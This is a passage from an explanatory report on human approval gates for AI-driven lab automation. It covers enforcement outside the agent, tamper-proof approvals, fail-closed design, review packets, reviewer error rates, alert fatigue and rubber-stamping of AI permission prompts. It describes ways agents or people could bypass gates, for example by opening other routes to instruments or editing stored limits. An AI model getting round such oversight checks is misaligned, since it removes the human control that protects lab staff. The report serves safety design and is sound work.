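The left side is the MTSR, capped at the value for experiments that run automatically. A request for 75 °C and 0.45 M is within both ranges but scores 120, so the software would send it to the gate. However, somebody has to think of the linking rule, because a schema without it would accept the same request.

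Strickland and colleagues based the idea on interviews with 18 experts from ten industrial organisations, nine of which raised human oversight and control. They recruited the experts through the professional network of Intellegens, the company where most of the team work, so the sample may over-represent organisations already investing in machine learning. The proposal concerns computational workflows, and the team has yet to test it in practice.

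They argue that approval gates become trivial once every request is an explicit, structured object. The software can then store a request, display it and record the answer with little extra programming, but a chemist still has to decide whether 120 °C is acceptable.

### Enforcement outside the agent

Because an instruction to wait for approval works only if the agent follows it, Du and colleagues recommend putting limits in the equipment's firmware or control system where possible, and otherwise in ordinary code that the agent cannot alter. They suggest a dedicated gateway between the agent's computer and the instruments. It lets the agent read a named set of channels and write only to those its task requires. The restriction applies to any agent or script, even one that tries to open its own connection.

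In Toronto, software running alongside the agent checked requests against the approved wells and the injection limit, while the program on the instrument's computer managed methods, queues and equipment. This arrangement works as long as requests have only one route to the instrument. For hazardous chemistry, the last program before the hardware should also require proof of approval, so that a request arriving by another route cannot run.

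People can also bypass a gate. Scientists often start instruments by hand from the manufacturer's software, and Du and colleagues warn that a lock protects equipment only if it applies to every route to that equipment. The campaign record in Toronto was another way around the gate. Anyone who can edit the stored limits can change what the gate allows, so a lab should restrict that access as tightly as the right to approve.

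### Approving one exact version

Suppose the chemist opens a proposal for 75 °C and 0.30 M, and the optimiser revises it to 0.45 M while the chemist is reading. If the software ties the approval only to the proposal's number, 212, the robot may run the 0.45 M version, which nobody has seen.

The usual remedy in software is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the full text of a document. Changing a single digit produces a different code. The gate would store the hash of the version of the document the chemist saw. The program that controls the robot would recalculate the hash just before execution and would not run the experiment if the two hashes differed. The hashed text should include the reagents and their suppliers, the amounts, the order of addition, the temperatures, the vessel and the version of the limits in force.

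The approval should also name the equipment. When a heater is busy, AutoDNA's agents can rewrite the program to use a free thermal cycler, an instrument that controls the temperature of small tubes. On a chemistry platform, a substitute might have a different safety cut-out or hold vials with a lower pressure rating. The software should therefore schedule the equipment before it asks for approval, or treat a substitution as a new version that needs its own approval.

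An approval for one experiment should also work only once. If the connection fails after the software sends a command, the robot may have carried it out even though no answer came back. Du and colleagues advise checking the execution record before sending anything again. Half of the refusals in Toronto were of duplicates, which would have repeated a measurement or wasted a slot in the queue there. On a platform that doses reagents, a duplicate could put twice the intended amount of oxidant into a vial.

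The same group warns against relying on an agent's memory of an approval instead of the record. If an agent recalls that "the chemist said 92 °C was fine", that approval may have applied only to last Tuesday's experiment, not to today's.

### Expiry and amendments

An approved experiment can become unsafe even if the proposal stays the same. After the approval, the lab may open a new bottle of solvent, a technician may replace a temperature probe, or a similar vial may leak overnight. Du and colleagues recommend that equipment locks expire safely if the program holding them fails. Human approvals also need an expiry rule.

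For a single experiment on the toluene platform, approval could last until the end of the working day. Without that limit, if the chemist approved the 92 °C run at 16:30 on Friday and the robot was busy until Saturday night, the experiment would start in an empty building. The chemist may be willing to let it run then, but should have to say so. Approval for a campaign can last longer, with an end date and a maximum number of experiments. Events that should immediately suspend either kind of approval include an accident or near-miss in similar conditions, a change of equipment and a revision of the hard limits.

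Amendments need a formal procedure because people will make them whether or not one exists. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) found the same thing in a study of AI agents that write software. The workflow had no rule for changing the task list during a round of work, but the coordinating agents added numbered amendments anyway, and the researchers approved them. This was better than the direct edit in Toronto because each change was at least numbered and approved.

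A good amendment form shows the old limit beside the new one, requires a reason, and calculates what the change allows. Raising the injection limit from 20 to 30 uses more instrument time. Raising the toluene campaign's temperature limit from 80 to 90 °C, with concentrations still capped at 0.5 M, would let the hottest possible mixture reach 140 °C instead of 130 °C. The researcher could approve the extra injections without anyone else, but the temperature change should go back to the process-safety specialist. The campaign can continue under its old limits in the meantime, unless the amendment is a response to a hazard.

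The form also has to be quick. The Toronto researcher had approved the original limit and could presumably have approved the new one in seconds. If an amendment takes a day, the lab can expect more edits to the database, which take a minute.

### When nobody replies

Many requests on the toluene platform will get no prompt reply, since its reviewer works only weekday office hours. The software can keep the proposal on hold, withdraw it, or pass it to a second approver with the same authority. It should never run the experiment because a timer has run out, since that would happen mostly at night and at weekends, when nobody is there to deal with an accident. Waiting for approval loses time, but a lab can reduce the loss by letting other experiments continue.

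Du and colleagues want any request outside the permitted range to "fail closed", meaning that the software blocks it before it reaches the hardware. The gate should also fail closed when it breaks down, so the robot should stay idle if the approval service is offline, the record is unreadable or the approver's identity can't be confirmed. If a reply arrives after the proposal has expired, the software should bring up the current version for a new decision without starting anything.

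Pauses during an experiment are harder, because doing nothing may be dangerous. Osprey can save its software's state and resume later, but warm reagents keep reacting in the meantime. Before a reaction starts, the approved plan should therefore specify what the platform does at each possible pause if no answer comes, such as stopping the feed, holding the temperature or adding a quenching agent. The chemist has to choose that action for the particular reaction. For example, if unreacted material has built up in the vessel, switching off the heat only postpones the reaction until somebody warms the vessel again.

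## What the reviewer needs to see and how many errors reviewers catch

If the software shows only the recipe for the toluene proposal at 75 °C and 0.45 M, the reviewer has to look up past runs, work out the heat and guess why the trigger fired. A review packet puts all of this information on one page, along with a list of what nobody has measured.

Even a rested reviewer with a good packet and a single proposal will miss some errors. Nobody seems to have measured how many errors chemists miss at an approval gate. The closest evidence is a small trial at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington state, and there are older figures from nuclear power, chemical plants and hospitals.

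### What goes in the packet

Universities already collect much of this information on paper. Caltech's *Laboratory Risk Assessment Tool* (2019) is a form on which researchers describe an experiment, tick the hazards that apply, identify the controls they need and analyse each step before they start. The form is meant for the person who designed the experiment. At a gate, the reviewer is looking at an experiment that software chose, so the packet also has to show how the experiment differs from past runs and why it needs approval.

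This is a possible packet for the toluene proposal. The vial size, stirring speed, reaction time and 20% uncertainty in the heat of reaction are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recipe | 1 ml in toluene in a sealed 2 ml vial; all reagents added at the start; stirred at 600 rpm; held at 75 °C for 2 hours; cooled to 25 °C before unloading |
| Nearest validated run | 52.5 °C and 0.30 M; the proposal is 22.5 °C hotter and 50% more concentrated |
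| Why it needs approval | No past run combined a high temperature with a high concentration, and the mixture could get hotter than toluene's boiling point of 111 °C |
| Worst credible outcome | The reaction releases its heat faster than the vial can lose it, the vial bursts, and hot, flammable toluene sprays over the neighbouring vials |
| Heat | A rise of 45 °C (36 to 54), to a maximum of 120 °C (111 to 129); no validated run could have exceeded 90 °C |
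| Pressure | 1.6 bar above atmospheric (1.3 to 2.0) if the reaction makes no gas |
| Missing data | Decomposition temperature of the mixture; amount of gas produced; pressure rating of the vial |
| Safer alternative | 75 °C and 0.30 M, with a maximum of 105 °C (99 to 111) |

The ranges matter as much as the central estimates. The estimated rise of 45 °C is below the 50 °C at which the lab's rules require a specialist, but the true rise could be 54 °C. Even at the lowest estimate, the mixture would reach its boiling point, so a more precise heat measurement probably wouldn't change who has to approve the proposal. The vial's pressure rating could matter much more, and finding it may only require checking the manufacturer's catalogue.

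The pressure entry is correct only if the reaction makes no gas. If a side reaction turned a tenth of the starting material into gas, with each molecule producing one molecule of gas, it would add about 1.5 bar at 120 °C and nearly double the pressure. A reviewer who sees "1.6 bar" without that condition could approve the experiment based on an assumption that nobody has checked.

The worst outcome should be described specifically enough for the reviewer to picture it and ask what would prevent it. *Communicating Safety Information* (2019), from the American Chemical Society's health and safety division (DCHAS), notes that the Texas Tech student sought advice from peers, but without a plan for the worst case, they had little to base their advice on.

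The safer alternative gives the reviewer a choice besides approving or refusing, and it shows what the lab would give up by being cautious. Here the lab would still learn how the reaction behaves at 75 °C, but at two-thirds of the concentration the optimiser proposed.

A packet can also be too thorough. DCHAS's *Mining the Chemical Literature* (2023) describes a trial of a rubric based on RAMP, a common scheme for recognising hazards, assessing and minimising risks, and preparing for emergencies. The rubric made users think carefully about risk, and about half of the respondents found it added value when they reviewed risk assessments. They complained mainly about the time it took, and asked for simpler wording, fewer categories and a clear definition of an acceptable assessment. A self-driving lab has an advantage because its software can fill in most of the packet.

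### The AutoLabs trials

The PNNL trial tested people working with AutoLabs, an AI system that turns a plain-language description of an experiment into instructions for Big Kahuna, a robot that dispenses, heats and stirs samples. AutoLabs asks the user about anything unclear, drafts the steps and checks its own draft. The user can then correct the steps before the robot runs them.

*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) used five experiments of increasing difficulty. The table shows the tasks and the errors that the trial's one expert reportedly missed.

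| Experiment | Task | Errors the expert missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eight calibration samples of naphthalene in methanol | None reported |
| 2 | Electrolyte solutions from three lithium salts, stirred at 40 °C | None reported |
| 3 | Imine synthesis in aqueous ammonia, at 60 °C overnight | Missing stirring commands |
| 4 | Ester synthesis at 80 °C, then dilution into a second set of vials | Caps and stirring speeds not assigned to the correct plates |
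| 5 | Ester synthesis with six reaction times, from 15 to 150 minutes | A stirring speed of zero and an unnecessary delay |

The team wrote a reference procedure for each experiment and scored AutoLabs against it in two ways. An F1 score combined the share of the steps AutoLabs generated that belonged in the procedure with the share of required steps that it included. A second score measured errors in the amount of each chemical in each vial.

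For comparison, the team ran 20 versions of AutoLabs ten times each with no human help. Whenever the system asked a question, an automated reply told it to use its best judgement and proceed.

Three data scientists or software engineers with little knowledge of chemical experiments then worked through all five tasks. On the simple and moderately difficult ones, their procedures were less accurate than those from the automated runs. Panapitiya and colleagues suggest that unclear answers from non-experts misled the system more than having no answers.

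This result shows that human involvement can make a plan worse. Reviewers at an approval gate could do the same if they can amend proposals they don't fully understand. The result doesn't show that non-experts are poor reviewers, because the team had told them to answer the system's questions and not to correct its mistakes unprompted.

The expert was a systems engineer who knew the robot well and had instructions to correct any error. Both scores were better with the expert than with the non-experts or in the automated runs on most of the experiments. In Experiment 3, AutoLabs left density out of its calculations but flagged the omission in its output. The expert noticed the flag, had the volumes recalculated, and thought a non-expert might have overlooked the flag. In Experiment 4, the expert noticed that the system had not added a solid first and had the system correct the order.

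The missed errors mostly concerned stirring, caps and delays. Panapitiya and colleagues say these are easy to overlook when an expert is concentrating on which chemicals go into each vial. But the expert caught one serious timing error in Experiment 5, an unintended delay that made the timers useless.

The trial measured departures from a reference procedure and included no deliberately dangerous experiment, but such errors can be dangerous in other reactions. Without stirring, two liquids may sit in separate layers and then react all at once when something mixes them. Experiment 4 heats methanol, which boils at about 65 °C, to 80 °C. This raises the pressure in a sealed vial and lets flammable vapour escape from an uncapped one.

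Software checks did not catch these errors either. All five procedures from the expert's sessions loaded into the robot's software and ran in simulation, and the robot itself ran Experiments 1 and 2. PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) reports that AutoLabs successfully translated the descriptions "in every instance". This is consistent with the errors in the table, because a robot can run a procedure that lacks a stirring step.

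The *AutoLabs* trial had only one expert, which is far too few to estimate how often experts miss errors, and it gives examples rather than a count of errors caught and missed. The preprint (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025) described the results as "near-expert". The journal version is more cautious and adds that sessions with a single user do not support broad conclusions.

The trial also used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, which newer models had long surpassed by the time the journal version appeared. Current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but that wouldn't make reviewers better at noticing the ones that remain.

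### Making omissions visible

Most of the errors the expert missed involved something left out of the procedure or assigned to the wrong place. A missing command is harder to notice than a wrong number because nothing on the page looks odd.

AutoLabs tended to leave out settings that the user had only implied. In the automated runs, it omitted a required step of cooling to 25 °C about half the time when the experiment's description didn't mention it. It almost never omitted the step in Experiment 4, where the description included an explicit instruction to cool.

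The toluene packet therefore lists stirring, the cap, the reaction time and cooling even if they match every earlier run. The software should not send a proposal to the reviewer if any of these fields is blank. It should also compare each field with the nearest validated run and highlight the differences, so that a stirring speed of zero stands out next to the usual 600 rpm.

Panapitiya and colleagues recommend a similar division of work, with experts overseeing the experiment's design and automated checks covering procedural details. The results of their checks partly support this. AutoLabs produced more accurate steps when it checked its draft against specific criteria one at a time. An open-ended search for any mistake was better at correcting chemical amounts but often made the steps less accurate.

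Both kinds of check rely on a language model. In *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), Panapitiya explains that the model receives the protocol with a checklist and can repeat the check until it is confident that no errors remain. A lab can use ordinary code to catch a missing stirring speed, since the code will find every blank field without depending on the model's confidence.

### What AI hazard assessors add

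Ordinary code can detect a missing stirring speed, but it can't identify that an unfamiliar solvent will react with an oxidant unless someone has written a rule for that pair. An AI hazard assessor might catch the reaction without such a rule, by reading the recipe and listing possible dangers for the reviewer. In the TEMPO project, it could have flagged the danger of combining DMSO with strong oxidants before the chemists reached that part of the plan.

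One such system is El Agente Seguro, which Kang, Leong and colleagues described in a June 2026 preprint. It is the chemical-safety agent that Liu and colleagues suggest adding to the Toronto system, and several people worked on both projects. The Toronto campaign ran without the agent, so it provides no evidence on how many hazards the agent would catch or whether its advice would change an approver's decision.

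There is more evidence on how well general AI models recognise laboratory hazards. LabSafety Bench has 765 multiple-choice questions based on OSHA rules. It also has 404 realistic laboratory scenarios in which a model has to identify hazards and predict the consequences of unsafe actions. None of the 19 models tested scored above 70% at identifying hazards. In an earlier version with only the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o outscored the human participants. The models tested are now old, so these results are weak evidence about the best current ones.

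Multiple-choice scores can also overstate a model's ability. *LABSHIELD* (2026) tested 32 models on 164 laboratory tasks, using images from several camera angles. On average, the models performed 32.0% worse on more open-ended safety tasks in professional laboratories than on general multiple-choice questions. They had particular difficulty interpreting hazards and planning safely. A reviewer at a gate also faces an open-ended task, because they have to identify dangers without a list of possible answers.

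None of these scores measures the catch rate at an approval gate. A benchmark question usually contains a known hazard, while most proposals at a gate may be harmless. An assessor that warned about every proposal would find all the hazards in the benchmark but be useless to a chemist. Missing a hazard is more dangerous than giving a false warning. *Predicting potentially hazardous chemical reactions using an explainable neural network* (2021) points out that models that predict the main products of reactions reasonably well may not be accurate enough for hazardous products, of which a safety tool must miss very few.

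### When a reassurance is wrong

Suppose an AI assessor looks up the product of the toluene reaction and finds a supplier's data sheet that lists its decomposition temperature as 240 °C. The mixture could reach 120 °C, so the assessor reports a low risk and a margin of 120 °C, which satisfies the 100 °C safety margin for calorimetry results. But the data sheet describes the pure, dry product, and the vial also contains a catalyst and leftover reagents that may make the product decompose at a much lower temperature. The sheet could also be wrong about the pure product, as the Optima Belle explosion showed.

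The reviewer might have asked for a test if the decomposition entry had been blank, but "low risk" gives them a reason not to. A better entry would be "240 °C, supplier's sheet, pure product, test method unknown", which shows the reviewer how weak the evidence is.

A calculation can mislead in the same way. In Experiment 3 of the AutoLabs study, the system entered "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia" into its tool for calculating concentrations, and the tool returned the wrong concentration. A reviewer is less likely to question a number from a calculator than one estimated by a language model.

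Whether an assessor helps overall depends on how much its reassurance weakens the human check. Let *a* be the share of hazardous proposals that the assessor flags, and *r* the share of the remaining hazards that the reviewer still catches. If the reviewer stops every hazard that the assessor flags, the share that gets through is

(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)

Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 80% of hazardous proposals and misses 20%. Suppose also that the reviewer's catch rate falls to 40% when an assessor's output is reassuring. If the assessor flags 90% of the hazards, only 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% get through. If it flags 50%, 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% get through, which is worse than having no assessor. At these invented rates, the assessor has to flag more than two-thirds of the hazards to reduce the number missed.

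A lab can avoid much of this problem by letting the assessor raise concerns but never clear a proposal. The packet would then list any hazards the assessor found, but would not show a green tick if the assessor found none. An empty list may still reassure a reviewer somewhat, so the packet should also name the hazards the assessor lacks the data to evaluate.

### Error rates for checkers in nuclear plants

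Engineers in other industries have had to estimate how often people catch errors when checking work. The best-known figures are in a 1983 handbook that Swain and Guttmann wrote for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It describes the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a method for estimating how often plant staff make mistakes and how often someone else notices them.

| Type of check | Chance of missing an error | Uncertainty range |
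|---|---|---|
| Routine, with written instructions | 10% | 2% to 50% |
| Routine, without written instructions | 20% | 4% to 100% |
| One-off, with a reason to be alert | 5% | 1% to 25% |
| Involves active work, such as taking a measurement | 1% | 0.2% to 5% |
| Second checker on a routine task | 50% | 10% to 100% |

These values rest largely on the handbook authors' judgement, which is why the ranges are so wide. They apply mainly to tasks with a known right answer, such as confirming that a valve is closed. A chemist deciding whether 75 °C and 0.45 M is safe has no such answer. The THERP figures are therefore probably optimistic for chemical judgement, though they may suit simpler parts of a review, such as checking that the recipe includes stirring.

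The differences between the rows are more useful than the exact percentages. Written instructions halve the estimated miss rate, which somewhat supports using a structured packet. Reviewers who measure something do far better than those who only read, so a specialist who orders a calorimetry test should catch more errors than one who relies on the packet. The 95% catch rate assumed for the toluene platform's specialist is plausible only if the specialist orders such tests.

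Adding a second reviewer helps less than it might seem. THERP assumes that the second checker on a routine task misses half of the errors the first one missed. If the first misses 10%, then 5% get through both, compared with 1% if each missed 10% independently. The second person tends to trust the first, and both may share the same blind spot. For example, two chemists who concentrate on the reagents could both overlook a missing cap.

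A single miss rate also doesn't show which kinds of error reviewers miss. The AutoLabs expert corrected several calculation and order-of-addition errors, but missed stirring errors in all three of the harder experiments. A lab that tested its reviewers only on wrong concentrations would underestimate how many errors they miss.

### The tenfold allowance in process safety

Chemical plants often use layer-of-protection analysis to decide whether they have enough safeguards. An engineer estimates how often something will go wrong, then multiplies that frequency by the chance that each independent safeguard fails. If a cooling failure happens once in ten years and an operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, the estimated accident rate is once in 100 years.

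Risk assessments usually assume that a human response fails one time in ten, which reduces the estimated risk tenfold. This figure applies only if the operator has a clear alarm, a simple action set out in writing and enough time to carry it out. The response must also be independent of the original failure and of the other safeguards.

A reviewer who catches a share *d* of harmful proposals reduces the risk by a factor of 1/(1 − *d*). A tenfold reduction therefore requires a catch rate of 90%, and the 80% assumed for the toluene platform's chemist gives only a fivefold reduction. Reviewing a proposal is also much harder than closing a valve when an alarm sounds. Layer-of-protection analysis usually counts no separate risk reduction for procedures, training or routine inspections, and an approval step resembles these at least as much as it resembles an alarm response. A cautious analyst could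 count no risk reduction for the approval step, as Stoessel does for manually started emergency cooling.

A single typing error can weaken both the trigger and the review, so a lab can't count them as two separate protections. Suppose someone enters the toluene reaction's heat as 15 kJ per mole instead of 150. The software then calculates a rise of 4.5 °C and a maximum of 79.5 °C. The proposal still goes to the gate because no past run combined these conditions, but it no longer appears to need a specialist, and the packet shows the chemist a temperature that looks safe.

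To make the review more independent, the packet should show the heat of reaction itself, where it came from and who entered it. A chemist may see nothing wrong with a maximum of 79.5 °C, but could well recognise 15 kJ per mole as far too low for that type of reaction.

### Double checks in a children's hospital

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital and compared what the nurses gave with the patients' records to identify errors.

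The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses nearly always did one, but the second nurse checked independently in only 36 cases (1%). In 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second, such as the result of a dose calculation. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none.

When the hospital required a double check, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant difference in errors between doses that were double-checked and doses that were not. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher. When the check was optional and nurses chose to do it, the odds were 29% lower. People may check better when they have a reason to, but the nurses who chose to check may also have differed in other ways. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average.

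The study provides little evidence about how well independent checks work, because it included so few of them. It also covers brief, repetitive tasks, whereas a chemist reviewing a proposed experiment is judging something unfamiliar and can take longer. The hospital's result applies best to labs where reviews have become routine, a problem that grows with the number of proposals.

But priming affects even a single careful review in chemistry. A packet that opens with "maximum temperature 79.5 °C, low risk" gives the chemist the answer before they have thought about it, much as one nurse tells the dose to another who is meant to check it. For proposals in the higher tiers, the software could first show only the recipe and ask for a rough estimate of the maximum temperature and the main hazard, then reveal its own figures. A chemist who knows that similar reactions release about 150 kJ per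 mole would estimate about 120 °C, and the 40 °C gap would expose the typing error.

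## Alert fatigue and rubber-stamping

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to warnings when most of them need no action. A chemist with one proposal to review can estimate the maximum temperature before looking at the software's figure, but after a thousand proposals, nearly all of them harmless, the same chemist may glance at the page and click "approve". Alert fatigue can thus lead to rubber-stamping, which means approving a proposal without examining it closely enough to find any reason to refuse it.

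Reviews get worse as their number grows, for at least three reasons. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, they defer to a system that is usually right, and repeated approval becomes a habit. All three may affect a tired reviewer at once, but each needs a different remedy.

### One real hazard in 112 reviews

Suppose a platform makes 10,000 proposals, which would take the toluene platform 100 days, and 10 of them are dangerous. The trigger sends nine of the dangerous proposals and 10% of the 9,990 safe ones to the chemist for review, while the tenth dangerous proposal runs without review. Of the 1,008 proposals the chemist has to review, 999 are false alarms, so only one in 112 is dangerous.

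In general, the share of reviewed proposals that are dangerous is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of all proposals that are dangerous, *s* is the share of dangerous proposals that the trigger catches, and *f* is the share of safe proposals that it flags. With *p* = 0.001, *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, the result is 0.9%. A trigger that caught all ten dangerous proposals would barely change this, because the chemist would then see ten hazards in 1,009 reviews. Reducing *f* to 1% would change it a great deal, to about one in 12. Safe proposals outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to one, so the false-alarm rate determines almost everything the reviewer sees.

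A perfect reviewer would approve 999 of the 1,008 proposals (99.1%) and refuse the nine hazardous ones, while a reviewer who approved everything unread would approve 100%. The two differ by only nine decisions in 100 days, so a high approval rate does not prove rubber-stamping. The number of refusals is also inconclusive, because a reviewer who refuses 30 proposals may have stopped all nine hazards or none.

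The chemist has about 14 reviews per working day. At 15 minutes each, they would take three and a half hours. The chemist would come across a real hazard about once every eight working days.

### Rare hazards are easier to miss

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search simulated images of baggage for targets. Reducing the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% increased the miss rate fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a later study of the same problem in cancer screening.

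Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, showed that experts at work also miss more targets when targets are rare. They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, too small a change for the radiologists to notice. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 cases in one sitting, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed before.

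The radiologists knew the later session was a study, so the two conditions differed in more than the frequency of cancer. But Evans and colleagues point out that the radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real, which would have made the difference in results smaller.

One in 112 cases at the approval gate is hazardous, which is close to the 1% rate in the hospital. If chemists missed hazards at the radiologists' rates, they would miss 2.7 of the nine hazards instead of 1.1. But judging a recipe is quite different from looking for a faint mark on an image, so these numbers only illustrate how large the effect could be.

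The rarity of each kind of hazard may matter as well as the overall hazard rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the nine hazards at the gate were all of different kinds, each would appear in about 0.1% of reviews. A chemist might stay alert to overheating and still overlook peroxides in an old bottle of tetrahydrofuran.

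Researchers disagree about the cause. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the published average may be too high.

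Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in studies that told people after every decision whether they were right. An approval gate unintentionally gives similar feedback when a chemist approves a proposal and nothing goes wrong. After a refusal, the experiment never runs, so the chemist doesn't find out whether the caution was justified.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) attribute many of the misses to haste. Their participants often knew a target was present but responded too quickly, and they could catch their mistakes when allowed to correct their last answer. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to look for a T among Ls, with a T on either 10% or 50% of the screens. After a quarter of the screens, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind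 wandering explained most of the difference in misses between the two conditions.

Which remedies are worth trying depends on why the chemist is rubber-stamping proposals. If the chemist is rushing, the software could hold each approved proposal for five minutes so that the chemist can withdraw the approval. If the chemist's mind is wandering, breaks should help more. Neither would do much about a chemist who sees the warning signs but has come to expect false alarms.

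### Deferring to a system that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found the bias in beginners and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. They also described complacency, a failure to monitor automation closely when other tasks compete for attention, as they do for a chemist who reviews proposals between their own experiments.

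The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a more recent experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured the size of the bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
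|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The AI system was fictional, and its suggestions were wrong far more often than a lab would tolerate. Users might trust a more accurate system more, since they would have less reason to doubt it, but this experiment did not test that.

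Other evidence suggests that experience can give more protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of readings in which the reader saw nothing unusual fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each group contributed only 30 such readings, and dismissing a false warning is a different skill from finding a hazard that the software has missed.

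Each proposal sent for approval is also a recommendation from the optimiser. In the example, 999 of the 1,008 proposals reviewed would have been safe to run, so the trigger's warning was a false alarm in each of those cases. The chemist therefore learns to trust the optimiser and discount the trigger, which makes approval more likely.

### Approval as a habit

The best evidence on habit comes from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running computer programs, has a manual mode in which it asks the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command.

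Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the early and late refusal rates come from different people. Mind-wandering or a growing belief that danger was rare could also explain some of the decline, so the study does not isolate the effect of habit. The testers had no work of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic replacement for these prompts. Still, the refusal rate was already very low at the start and fell by more than two-thirds within a single session.

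### Drug alerts in hospitals

Prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact, and doctors override most of the warnings. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts in 2020. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that override rates for drug-interaction alerts ranged from 56.3% to 95.6%.

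Overriding an alert can be appropriate, for example if the doctor already plans to monitor the patient. Across the studies in the review, the share of drug-interaction overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. Doctors who override nine alerts in ten could therefore be using sound judgement or being neglectful, depending on the hospital.

*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers 4,120 alerts about drugs and kidney function over three years. Prescribers who received 20 or fewer alerts overrode 70% of them on average, while those who received more overrode 90.5%. The researchers examined 289 overrides and considered only 29.4% of them appropriate. The higher override rate among prescribers who received more alerts is consistent with fatigue, but they may also have had different patients.

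A doctor who overrides a drug alert and a chemist who approves a flagged proposal both go ahead despite a warning. But the doctor has usually written the order, often knows the patient, and may decide in seconds, while the chemist is judging a choice made by software and has more time. Hospital override rates therefore can't predict how often chemists will approve proposals, although the hospital studies do show that trained professionals routinely dismiss warnings, including some they should heed.

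### Alarm limits in chemical plants

Chemical plants try to prevent alert fatigue by limiting how many alarms each operator receives. EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, rates an average of one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation as very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, gives similar targets, with about 150 alarms per operator per day as acceptable and about 300 as the most an operator can manage. It also suggests that roughly 80% of alarms be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

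These rates are much too high for an approval gate. One alarm every ten minutes is 48 in an eight-hour day, and 48 reviews at 15 minutes each would take 12 hours. An operator who gets an alarm can often follow a prepared response, whereas a chemist has to work out whether there is a problem. A lab should set its own limit by timing careful reviews and deciding how many hours a day its reviewers can spend on them.

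The principle behind the guidance applies to self-driving labs better than the numbers do. An alarm should require the operator to act, and engineers treat frequent alarms that need no action as a fault in the alarm system. By this standard, a trigger that produces 999 false alarms for every nine hazards needs redesigning, however conscientious the chemist is.

### Permission prompts for coding agents

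Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier article on the same product, says that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, the figure was 97%. Anthropic infers from the high rate that many users click through without reading. This inference is weak because careful users would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. The low catch rate in the tester study is much better evidence.

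Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently read some requests. They may also find a plan easier to judge than a single command, which supports asking chemists to approve complete experiments. But comparing plans with single commands is not entirely fair, because a user can reject a safe plan for being the wrong way to do the job.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The lab equivalent would be a chemist who tires of reviewing proposals slightly above 80 °C and has the limit raised to 100 °C.

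None of the self-driving labs described so far has published comparable figures on how often its reviewers approve proposals, how long they take or how many hazards they miss. It is reasonable to infer from other fields that chemists at approval gates suffer from alert fatigue, but nobody has measured it yet.

### Signs of rubber-stamping

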